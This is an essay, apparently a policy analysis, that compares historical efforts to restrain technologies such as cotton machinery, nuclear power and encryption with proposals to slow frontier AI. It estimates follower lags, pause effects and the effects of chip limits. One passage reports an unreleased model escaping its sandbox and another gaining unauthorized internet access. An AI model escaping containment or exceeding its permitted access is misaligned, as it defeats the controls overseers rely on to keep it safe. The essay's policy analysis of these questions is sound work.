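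Critics object that people still have a choice. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes up the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. If a rival has already adopted a technology, a government may find it dangerous to go without. But that pressure depends on what the rival does, and would ease if both agreed to wait.

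### How far the followers trail

We can't observe how soon someone else would have invented the telephone without Bell, but AI developers release models so often that we can measure how far each one trails the leader. This lag is easiest to track for open-weight models (those anyone can download), the best of which are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

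The 93-day gap overstates how long Moonshot would have needed to replace Anthropic. It includes the 29 days since Moonshot published Kimi's files on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's release. Customers could already use Moonshot's model over the internet on 23 October, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, about 52 days after Anthropic's model became available.

The leading American companies are closer still. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 on a general index from the research group Epoch AI. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1. If any one of these companies had closed that month, the best available AI would have been little or no worse.

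The answer depends a great deal on the test. The estimated lags in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* range from about three months on its general index in October 2025 to about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the cyber skills of closed models with those of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The British government's AI Security Institute had found a slightly shorter lag for two earlier Chinese models (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

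| Source | What the test covers | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

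Public benchmarks may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind on those with public data, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The estimated gap also depends on which of two general indexes is used. On the one Willison cites, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher at its release than Claude Fable 5.1, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi.

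Forecasts based on these lags haven't been very reliable either. Dborin extended the trend in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* and predicted that open models would draw level on that date. On that day, Raschka found the best of them three months behind. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on some important benchmarks (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026)). Barry's later figure for cyber skills still falls at the lower end of Amodei's range, so the two findings are compatible.

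### Hidden models and borrowed answers

Release dates don't show when a developer first had a working model. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag between the developers themselves is:

true lag = lag between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

If a leader releases its model three months before a follower does, but held it back for four months while the follower held its model back for one, the true lag is six months. A leader that becomes more cautious about releasing models will therefore appear to be losing its lead, even if its research is as far ahead as before.

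Followers may also depend on the leader by training their models on its answers, a method known as distillation. If Chinese developers relied heavily on distillation, their short lags would reflect how fast they can copy Anthropic and OpenAI, and they would progress more slowly without those companies.

How much Chinese labs rely on distillation is in dispute. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Chinese AI went quiet for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, which encouraged the view that Chinese progress depended on it. Moonshot said that the gains in its earlier model, Kimi K3, came from its own design work, and it then released Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the new defences. The newsletter Interconnects judges that distillation played at most a fairly small part in Kimi K3. The timing of K3.1 Pro is only modest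 evidence against dependence on distillation, since Moonshot could have collected answers from Anthropic's models before the defences went up.

A model that few people could use offers a better test. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. Zhipu could not easily have trained on Mythos Preview's answers, but it could have learned from other models released in the meantime, and it knew from Anthropic's announcement that such a model was possible.

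Chinese developers manage these short lags with far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The Chinese companies probably manage with less partly because they are more efficient and partly because the Americans have already paid to find out what works. The second advantage would vanish if the Americans stopped.

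In that case the measured lag would seriously understate the delay, because matching a level someone else has reached is easier than going beyond it. In May 2026 Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, or about 2 points a month. Suppose that all American developers stopped and Chinese developers, working alone, gained only 1 point a month. Had they continued, the Americans would have gained 48 points in two years. The Chinese, starting 8 points behind, would need 56 months to reach the same level, a delay of 32 months instead of four. The slower pace is hypothetical, but with any slowdown, the delay would be longer for more distant levels.

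A short lag therefore shows that the leader is replaceable, but not that the whole field was bound to exist. The leading developers use chips from the same few factories, build on the same published research and depend on investors with similar hopes. These shared conditions help explain why the developers are so close together, just as the dynamo helps explain why Hall and Héroult invented the same process in the same year. If investors lost confidence in the field, the company in second place would struggle too.

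## The policy test: have governments changed the course of a technology?

Every AI developer needs chips and investors, so a government that could change the supply of either would have more influence than one that restrained a single company. Governments have tried to control technologies for centuries, often with results they didn't intend.

A government that tries to restrain a technology can prevent it, delay it, drive it to another country or change the form it takes. A ban prevents a machine only if nobody builds it anywhere. The ban relocates the machine if a manufacturer moves abroad to use it, and changes the machine's form if engineers redesign it to comply.

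### Bans on emigration and exports

For more than a century, British governments tried to keep the country's techniques at home. A law of 1719 punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and in 1750 Parliament raised the fine to £500 per worker. In 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen, and it later extended the ban to machines and plans. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 and manufacturers export machines freely from 1843.

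The technology spread abroad despite the bans. In 1783 a German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, began building a water-powered cotton mill near Düsseldorf. He named it Cromford, after the Derbyshire village where Arkwright had opened his. Samuel Slater sailed for America in 1789, having memorized the designs of Arkwright's machines.

The French recruited on a larger scale, according to a draft of *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2015). The French state paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. In Toulouse, one manufacturer hired 12 engineers from Britain to build a six-storey mill, and other French firms then hired away four of them. A manufacturer in Amiens brought over English workers every year from 1788 to 1790.

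Even so, machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London in the early 1800s. Juhász thinks the British bans were partly responsible. The French could get plans for the machines, but they had few people with long experience of running them.

The bans therefore probably caused some delay. Arkwright's mill opened in 1771, and Germany had one about 12 years later and the United States about 19 years later. The bans can't have delayed the first mill in either country by more than those gaps, and they probably caused only part of the delay, since low wages gave many European manufacturers little reason to adopt the machines quickly. The export ban also gave foreign engineers a market, because their customers couldn't legally buy British machines. By the 1840s British machine makers were asking Parliament to lift it.

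### What Napoleon's blockade did for French cotton

In late 1806 Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to British goods to weaken Britain's economy. The blockade protected some French regions from British yarn much more than others, and Juhász used this unintended difference to measure how protection affects an industry that lags behind its competitors.

Smugglers still brought British goods into France. French troops guarded the northern coast fairly well, but the British navy controlled the Mediterranean, and Spain opened to British trade after it revolted against French rule in 1808. Yarn that had crossed the Channel now travelled through Gibraltar, Malta, Gothenburg or the North Sea island of Heligoland. Juhász traced these routes from ship movements reported in a shipping newspaper and calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department, counting a kilometre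 by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average effective distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with the largest increases in the north-west.

She then compared 88 departments in 1803 and 1812, using this equation:

spindles per 1,000 people = department effect + year effect + γ × ln(effective distance to London)

The number of spindles, each of which twists one thread, measures the capacity of the spinning machines. The department and year effects serve the same purpose as the city and year effects in Fernihough and O'Rourke's study of coal. Her estimate of γ is about 33, so a department whose effective distance tripled gained roughly 36 more spindles per 1,000 people than one whose distance stayed the same. This effect was large, since moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disruption adds about as many spindles per head as the average department had in 1812.

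From 1803 to 1812, the number of spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. The two leading departments were around Lyon at the start of this period and in the north, near the Channel, by the end. Along the Spanish border, mechanized spinning firms went bankrupt. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new machines to adopt, show no similar pattern. Nearness to coal or fast streams does not explain the result, and neither do differences in army conscription.

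The effect outlasted the war. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Cotton firms in those places also produced more per worker thirty years later. In the published article, Juhász (2018) found that the protected regions had higher industrial output per head only until the second half of the nineteenth century.

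Comparing French departments can show where the industry grew, but not how much France as a whole gained, because some of the northern growth may have come at the expense of the south. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after 1815, so its spinners never faced full competition. Still, French cotton exports grew substantially after the war, even relative to Britain's, and as late as 1850 other continental European countries had much smaller cotton industries.

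Napoleon disliked cotton because the raw material came by sea, and in 1810 he put high tariffs on it and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead. His policy had a large and lasting effect on a technology, but it built up a cotton industry he didn't want.

### Why the British state sided with the machines

Craftsmen sometimes persuaded rulers to ban machines, such as the ribbon loom, which wove many ribbons at once. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it in 1685 and again in 1719, and Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. But a merchant had brought one from the Netherlands to Basel, outside the Empire, in the 1660s, and Basel became a leading centre of ribbon-making. The bans delayed the loom's adoption in much of Germany and moved the business to Switzerland.

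British workers tried to stop machines by breaking them. A crowd destroyed Hargreaves's jennies in 1768, and rioters wrecked one of Arkwright's mills in 1779. Lancashire's magistrates responded that destroying machines in one place would only move them to another. They added that if Parliament banned the machines, foreigners would use them to Britain's disadvantage. AI companies now make much the same argument about China.

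Parliament sided with the magistrates. In 1809 it repealed a 1551 ban on gig mills, machines that raised the surface of woollen cloth. When the Luddites began smashing knitting frames in the Midlands in 1811, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

Earlier rulers had often sided with craftsmen because they feared unrest. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that this changed because merchants and manufacturers gained political influence, and because competition with other states gave governments more to lose by refusing a useful machine. Most of the workers who lost their trades had no vote. Britain was also paying for a war with France, and cotton was its fastest-growing export.

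Resistance worked better when the machine offered little advantage. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England broke threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The government rebuked some local magistrates for urging farmers to give the machines up. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that this was the most effective machine-breaking of the century, since many farmers didn't bring the machines back for years. Winter labour was so cheap that farmers lost little by waiting.

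### What someone in 1750 could have foreseen

In a 2020 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, imagined someone in 1750 who knew industrialization was coming and wanted it to go well for people in the year 2000. He doubted that this person could have done anything that would foreseeably have helped.

Cotton shows why he may be right. A kind-hearted person in 1750 might well have supported spinning machines because they promised cheap clothes for the poor. Nobody then could have predicted that American planters would meet the mills' demand for cotton with slave labour. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

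Parliament could regulate textile mills in 1833 without much foresight because it could see what they were like. That year's Factory Act banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited older children's hours and provided for four inspectors. It changed how mills operated without driving them abroad, but it came 62 years after Arkwright opened his first mill at Cromford. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown, and by the time people understand them, changing it has become expensive.

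AI policymakers in 2026 have some of the advantages that policymakers had in 1833. They know which companies and data centres matter, and they can test what the models do, so they can reasonably predict what a rule would do over the next few years. Garfinkel's doubt is still hard to answer for effects fifty years away.

### Nuclear technology, cloning and encryption

More recent governments have had some successes:

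| Technology | Main form of restraint | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Safety rules, public opposition, early closures | Delay in the West; much new building has moved to China |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties, inspections, security guarantees | Slower spread; nine countries have them |
| Human cloning | National bans and scientists' disapproval | Prevention since the first cloned sheep in 1996 |
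| Strong encryption | American export rules, mostly lifted in 2000 | Weaker products abroad for several years |

Barnett and colleagues claim that restraint works only where a good substitute exists, and nuclear power fits that claim. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 9 per cent, and coal and gas made up much of the difference. But France decided in 1974 to build reactors quickly and eventually got about 70 per cent of its electricity from them, so a government's decision mattered a great deal within its own borders.

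Nuclear weapons fit the theory less well because countries have held back from them without an obvious substitute. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Sweden gave up its weapons programme, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Barnett and colleagues could reply that many other countries held back because the United States had promised to defend them, which is a substitute of sorts, but Sweden and South Africa had no such promise. Still, restraint only limited the spread of the bomb after it had been invented.

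People got around the encryption rules much as they had got around the ban on exporting machinery. In 1997 supporters of PGP, an encryption program, printed its code as books, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a computer. The rules still made commercial software less secure, because American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption. Many websites went on accepting the weak version long after the rules had gone, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could exploit this.

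Barnett and colleagues argue that the ban on cloning proves little so far, because cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage. That seems fair, and it suggests that how soon a technology gives an advantage matters as much as whether it has a substitute.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives a longer list of technologies that people have slowed down out of caution, including genetically modified food, geoengineering, and much medical research. Some of the early scientists who spliced DNA from different organisms agreed to stop certain experiments, and later resumed work under guidelines that prohibited a few of those experiments.

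In one of her medical examples, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s. The bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Companies in other countries could have developed a vaccine, but none brought one to market in that time. Barnett and colleagues could call penicillin a partial substitute because it treats strep infections, but it was clearly not good enough for the people who died.

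Grace also uses penicillin to argue that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. If such a useful drug could go undeveloped for eleven years with no one holding it back, a modest obstacle might delay others for longer.

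Many of her examples are a poor guide to AI, which quickly benefits whoever uses it, much as spinning machines did. A vaccine mostly benefits patients, many of them poor, and a country that lacks it doesn't lose a war as a result. A government that restrains AI will therefore meet more resistance. Grace is more convincing when she criticizes the habit of treating any delay that can't last forever as worthless.

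Restraint also depends on whether inspectors can find the technology. Making a nuclear weapon takes large plants to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, while anyone could copy an encryption program onto a disk. AI resembles nuclear weapons while a developer is training a frontier model in a huge data centre, but it's much more like encryption once the model is a file that someone can copy. A government that wants to control AI therefore has a better chance before the model is trained than afterwards.

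### The effect of chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers, and the US government then restricted some of those too. It has also loosened the rules at times. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China one of its better chips if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

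People evade these controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. But a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, whereas one emigrant mechanic could teach a whole town to build spinning machines.

Nobody has measured how much the controls delay Chinese AI, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them. The gap between Chinese and American models, three to seven months on most tests, gives a rough upper limit. The controls could have delayed China's best models by more than that only if China would otherwise have taken the lead.

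The controls may have had a larger effect on how much AI China can run. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022. Chinese companies have also invested less, so the controls explain only part of the gap. A country with a seventh of the computing power can train a good model but run far fewer copies of it, which will matter more as AI takes over research.

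The French experience suggests that the controls could help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. By keeping out the best foreign chips, the controls protect them much as Napoleon's blockade protected spinners in northern France. In an article by the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász warned against applying her results to modern trade policy, since companies now move technology across borders more easily and countries may catch up without protection. She added that the argument for protection applies only to countries behind the technological frontier. China's chipmakers are behind it, and the controls are meant to stop the easy movement of technology she described.

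The comparison has limits. French spinners used cheap, mostly hand-operated machines and could hire people who knew how to build them. An advanced lithography machine costs well over $100 million and depends on thousands of suppliers. The controls are therefore likely to hold China back for longer than British competition held back the French, but they may leave China with a stronger chip industry. This trade-off is better for the United States if the most important years for AI come soon.

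### Pauses inside AI companies

No government has yet made a leading developer stop training. But two companies slowed down voluntarily in 2026, which gives some idea of what a compulsory pause would do.

In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company also had early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause led OpenAI to make a lasting change to its frontier training, which now runs without live internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier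 AI risk*.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, about a month after GPT-6.1 had been due.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve the model's alignment, and said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

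Forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the effect on dangerous capabilities much lower. Their model predicts that the pause will postpone them by a median of two to three days, which Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks is slightly too low. By the model's estimate, each day of Anthropic's pause delays dangerous AI by about an hour and a half. Both assessments could be right. A company may lose its lead by pausing for six weeks and still hardly change when dangerous capabilities arrive, because Anthropic's researchers and everyone else kept working.

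A repeated delay has more effect than a single one. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Roughly:

total delay = number of new models × length of each wait × share of research speed lost while waiting

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate the delay to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They explain that it is so short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait. An example with invented inputs gives the same total. If developers built seven new models on the way to some milestone, waited 60 days each time and worked 30 per cent more slowly during each wait, they would reach it 126 days later.

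| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pause in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
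| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5–5 months |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they aren't independent. The model assumes that AI will speed up AI research enormously. If the speedup comes more slowly than predicted, the dates will be later and the delays will differ. But the model's general point is sound: stopping one activity causes little delay if researchers can do something nearly as useful in the meantime.

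### Amodei's proposals and the objection from Sacks

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly so that work on reducing the risks could keep up.

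Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), details a proposed law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block the release, or even the training, of a dangerous model, and the waiting period would become compulsory. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly supports this combination of state laws and liability.

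Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making AI safe could take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would pause research now while trying to negotiate a joint slowdown. The modelled figures support Lifland's argument about time, since a 60-day wait gains about four months and Amodei had hoped in September to gain an extra year or two.

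David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. In September he had said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

He has some historical grounds for suspicion. Wool and silk makers got Parliament to ban most printed cottons in 1721, and guilds often presented their own interests as everyone's. Anthropic could also afford compulsory audits more easily than a start-up could. But a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for the waiting period, which applies only to models significantly stronger than existing ones and would let followers catch up. Lawmakers could therefore meet much of the objection by applying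 the costliest rules only to the few companies at the frontier.

The plan has little political support so far. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had found the president and Congress in no hurry in September. In 1812 the state protected machines, as most manufacturers wanted, whereas in 2026 the government is reluctant to impose the restraint that the leading AI companies are asking for. This suggests that rivalry with other countries matters more to the government than the companies' wishes.

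### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement with China would weaken the argument that restraint only helps a rival. The two governments have made a start with a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which the White House announced in September 2026 and Amodei welcomed.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

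These steps resemble the beginning of nuclear arms control. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature about five years later, in July 1968. If AI diplomacy moved at the same speed, a treaty would come in late 2031. Chinese developers trail American ones by months, so five years is a long time for either government to hold back in the hope of a deal.

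A treaty would also need inspections. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and look for undeclared plants. The Americans and the Chinese could probably find each other's largest data centres from satellite pictures and electricity use, but it's much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In their statement, the employees ask for work on tools for checking this, and governments could pay for that work before they agree on any limit.

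## Combining the tests into an estimate for AI

Historians may never agree on what caused the British takeoff, but a policymaker can still work out what each explanation would imply for AI.

| Explanation | Condition in Britain | Counterpart in AI | How widely held in late 2026 | Who could change it | What a change would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor prices | Labour expensive relative to energy and machines | Wages above the cost of using an AI agent | Rich countries, and more of the others as costs fall | Governments with most of the world's demand, acting together | Timing and form |
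| Coal | Plentiful coal near cities and ports | Advanced chips | Many users, but almost all production in one firm | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others | Timing and leadership |
| Institutions | Secure rewards; rivalry between states | Rules on copyright, liability and company control; rivalry between the United States and China | Developers succeed under two very different systems | Each government at home, or both together | Form and leadership; timing if both act |
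| Knowledge | Scientists and craftsmen who shared what they knew | Research methods, skilled staff and the models' files | Several companies in two countries, months apart | Developers, and governments through security rules | Leadership, and timing by some months |

None of these changes would mainly affect whether transformative AI occurs. An indefinite worldwide restriction might prevent it, but no single government could impose one. Even people who want strict limits mostly propose a delay. In July 2026 six researchers published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, although they think people can't prevent it permanently (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training until developers can proceed safely.

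Fewer people control chips than control any of the other conditions. TSMC dominates production. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. China has about 11 per cent, which Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031.

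The companies that own most of the chips are not the ones that train most of the best models. Epoch AI thinks frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so if one of them closed, others could find chips to expand. It also says the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. Their computing power could then grow only about as fast as the world's chip supply, so a limit on production would slow them more than it would today.

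### A twelve-month pause by one country

Suppose that all American developers stop improving their models for 12 months, and that the best Chinese developer is 3 months behind, roughly the lag Raschka measured. If the Chinese developer keeps its old speed, it reaches the Americans' last level after 3 months and spends the other 9 going beyond it. The world's best model is then 3 months behind where it would have been. Had the pause lasted only 2 months, the Americans would have resumed before anyone caught up, and the delay would have been 2 months. So:

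maximum delay = the shorter of the pause and the follower's lag

This is a maximum because the Americans could use the pause to plan their next models and buy chips. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places a developer's progress after a pause somewhere between returning to its old rate and catching up to where it would have been. The more the developer catches up, the smaller the lasting delay.

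If only one American company stopped, the delay would be close to zero. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's September essay, reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

The rule assumes that the follower doesn't need the leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, leaving it no new models or methods to copy. If the lead is 6 months and closing it takes 12, the Chinese move at half their old speed once they are alone. The rule then becomes:

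delay = P − (s × P − L), or P if the follower never catches up

P is the length of the pause and L is the follower's lag, both in months, and s is the follower's speed during the pause as a fraction of its old speed. At half speed, the Chinese developer makes 6 months' progress in a 12-month pause. The first 3 months of that progress close the lag, so the frontier advances by 3 months instead of 12 and ends up 9 months behind schedule.

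| Follower's speed during the pause | Delay from a 12-month pause with a 3-month lag |
|---|---|
| One third (implied by a 4-month American lead) | 11 months |
| One half (6-month lead) | 9 months |
| Two thirds (8-month lead) | 7 months |
| Unchanged | 3 months |
| One fifth faster | About 2.5 weeks |

A follower might speed up if it could hire the leader's staff or rent its idle chips.

An American government would probably not wait the full year. At half speed, the Chinese developer catches up after six months. A president determined to keep the lead would end the pause then, making the delay six months instead of nine. AI Futures Project similarly thinks that slowing down at home can gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades.

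### A limit on everyone's chips

If a limit applies to every developer, no follower can make up the lost progress. Knowing how closely AI progress depends on computing power helps in estimating the limit's effect.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure progress by the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, an agent's task length depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. Both sources of progress therefore depend on computing power, and in the long run:

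growth of task length = constant × growth of computing power

If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of task length. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with small and large models trained in the same way. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They consider this evidence consistent with the model but not decisive.

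On this model, a 12-month limit that halved the growth of computing power everywhere would delay the frontier by 6 months. Whitfill and colleagues' own forecast is for a slowdown that nobody imposes, the slower growth in OpenAI's computing power that its spending plans implied from about 2028. They calculated that agents would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 as a result. Those dates now look too late, because AI has advanced very quickly since about the summer of 2026, as Amodei wrote that September, but the proportional rule may still be roughly right.

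The model's estimate would overstate the delay if AI systems could improve training methods without many more experiments, which the model assumes they cannot do. The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to training or to chip production. AI Futures Project warns that if an agreement restricts training while companies keep buying chips, the unused chips could make progress very fast once the agreement collapses. A limit on chip production would prevent that stockpile from building up.

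### Weighing the explanations

Whether an American pause or the chip limit delays AI more depends on which explanation best fits AI. In a purely illustrative example, a pause delays AI by 9 months if knowledge is decisive, because the Chinese then need American ideas, and by 3 months otherwise. The chip limit delays AI by 6 months if chips are decisive. If they aren't, the delay is 3 months, because developers escape half of the limit's effect by using fewer chips, finding better methods or cheating with their governments' help.

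Let C be the probability that chips are decisive and K the probability that knowledge is. The expected delays in months are:

American pause of one year = 3 + 6K

chip limit of one year = 3 + 3C

If both measures last five years, the same assumptions give 3 + 30K and 15 + 15C.

| Probabilities | One-year pause | One-year chip limit | Five-year pause | Five-year chip limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips 35%, knowledge 35% | 5.1 | 4.1 | 13.5 | 20.3 |
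| Chips 60%, knowledge 10% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| Chips 15%, knowledge 60% | 6.6 | 3.5 | 21.0 | 17.3 |

Over one year, the American pause causes more delay than the chip limit unless chips are more than twice as likely as knowledge to be decisive. Over five years, the chip limit causes more delay unless the probability that knowledge is decisive exceeds 40 per cent plus half the probability that chips are. Someone who gives chips a 25 per cent chance would therefore have to give knowledge more than 52.5 per cent to prefer the five-year pause. Moving probability between factor prices and institutions doesn't affect either comparison.

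Probabilities like those in the first row seem reasonable. Wages already make AI worth using across the rich world, and companies with very different owners, under very different governments, have built capable models, so neither condition is likely to hold AI back. But how long a measure lasts matters more than the exact probabilities. A one-year measure causes a delay of at most nine months, whatever the weights. A five-year chip limit delays the frontier by at least 15 months on these assumptions. A five-year American pause is hardly realistic, since China would take the lead within about six months.

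### Causes that work only together

The explanations may be "complementary rather than competing", as Crafts (2010) suggested of Allen's and Mokyr's in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, whereas averaging assumes that only one is right. *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, an essay on LessWrong, describes Mokyr as explaining the supply of inventions and Allen as explaining the demand for them. An economy with only one of the two would not have industrialized.

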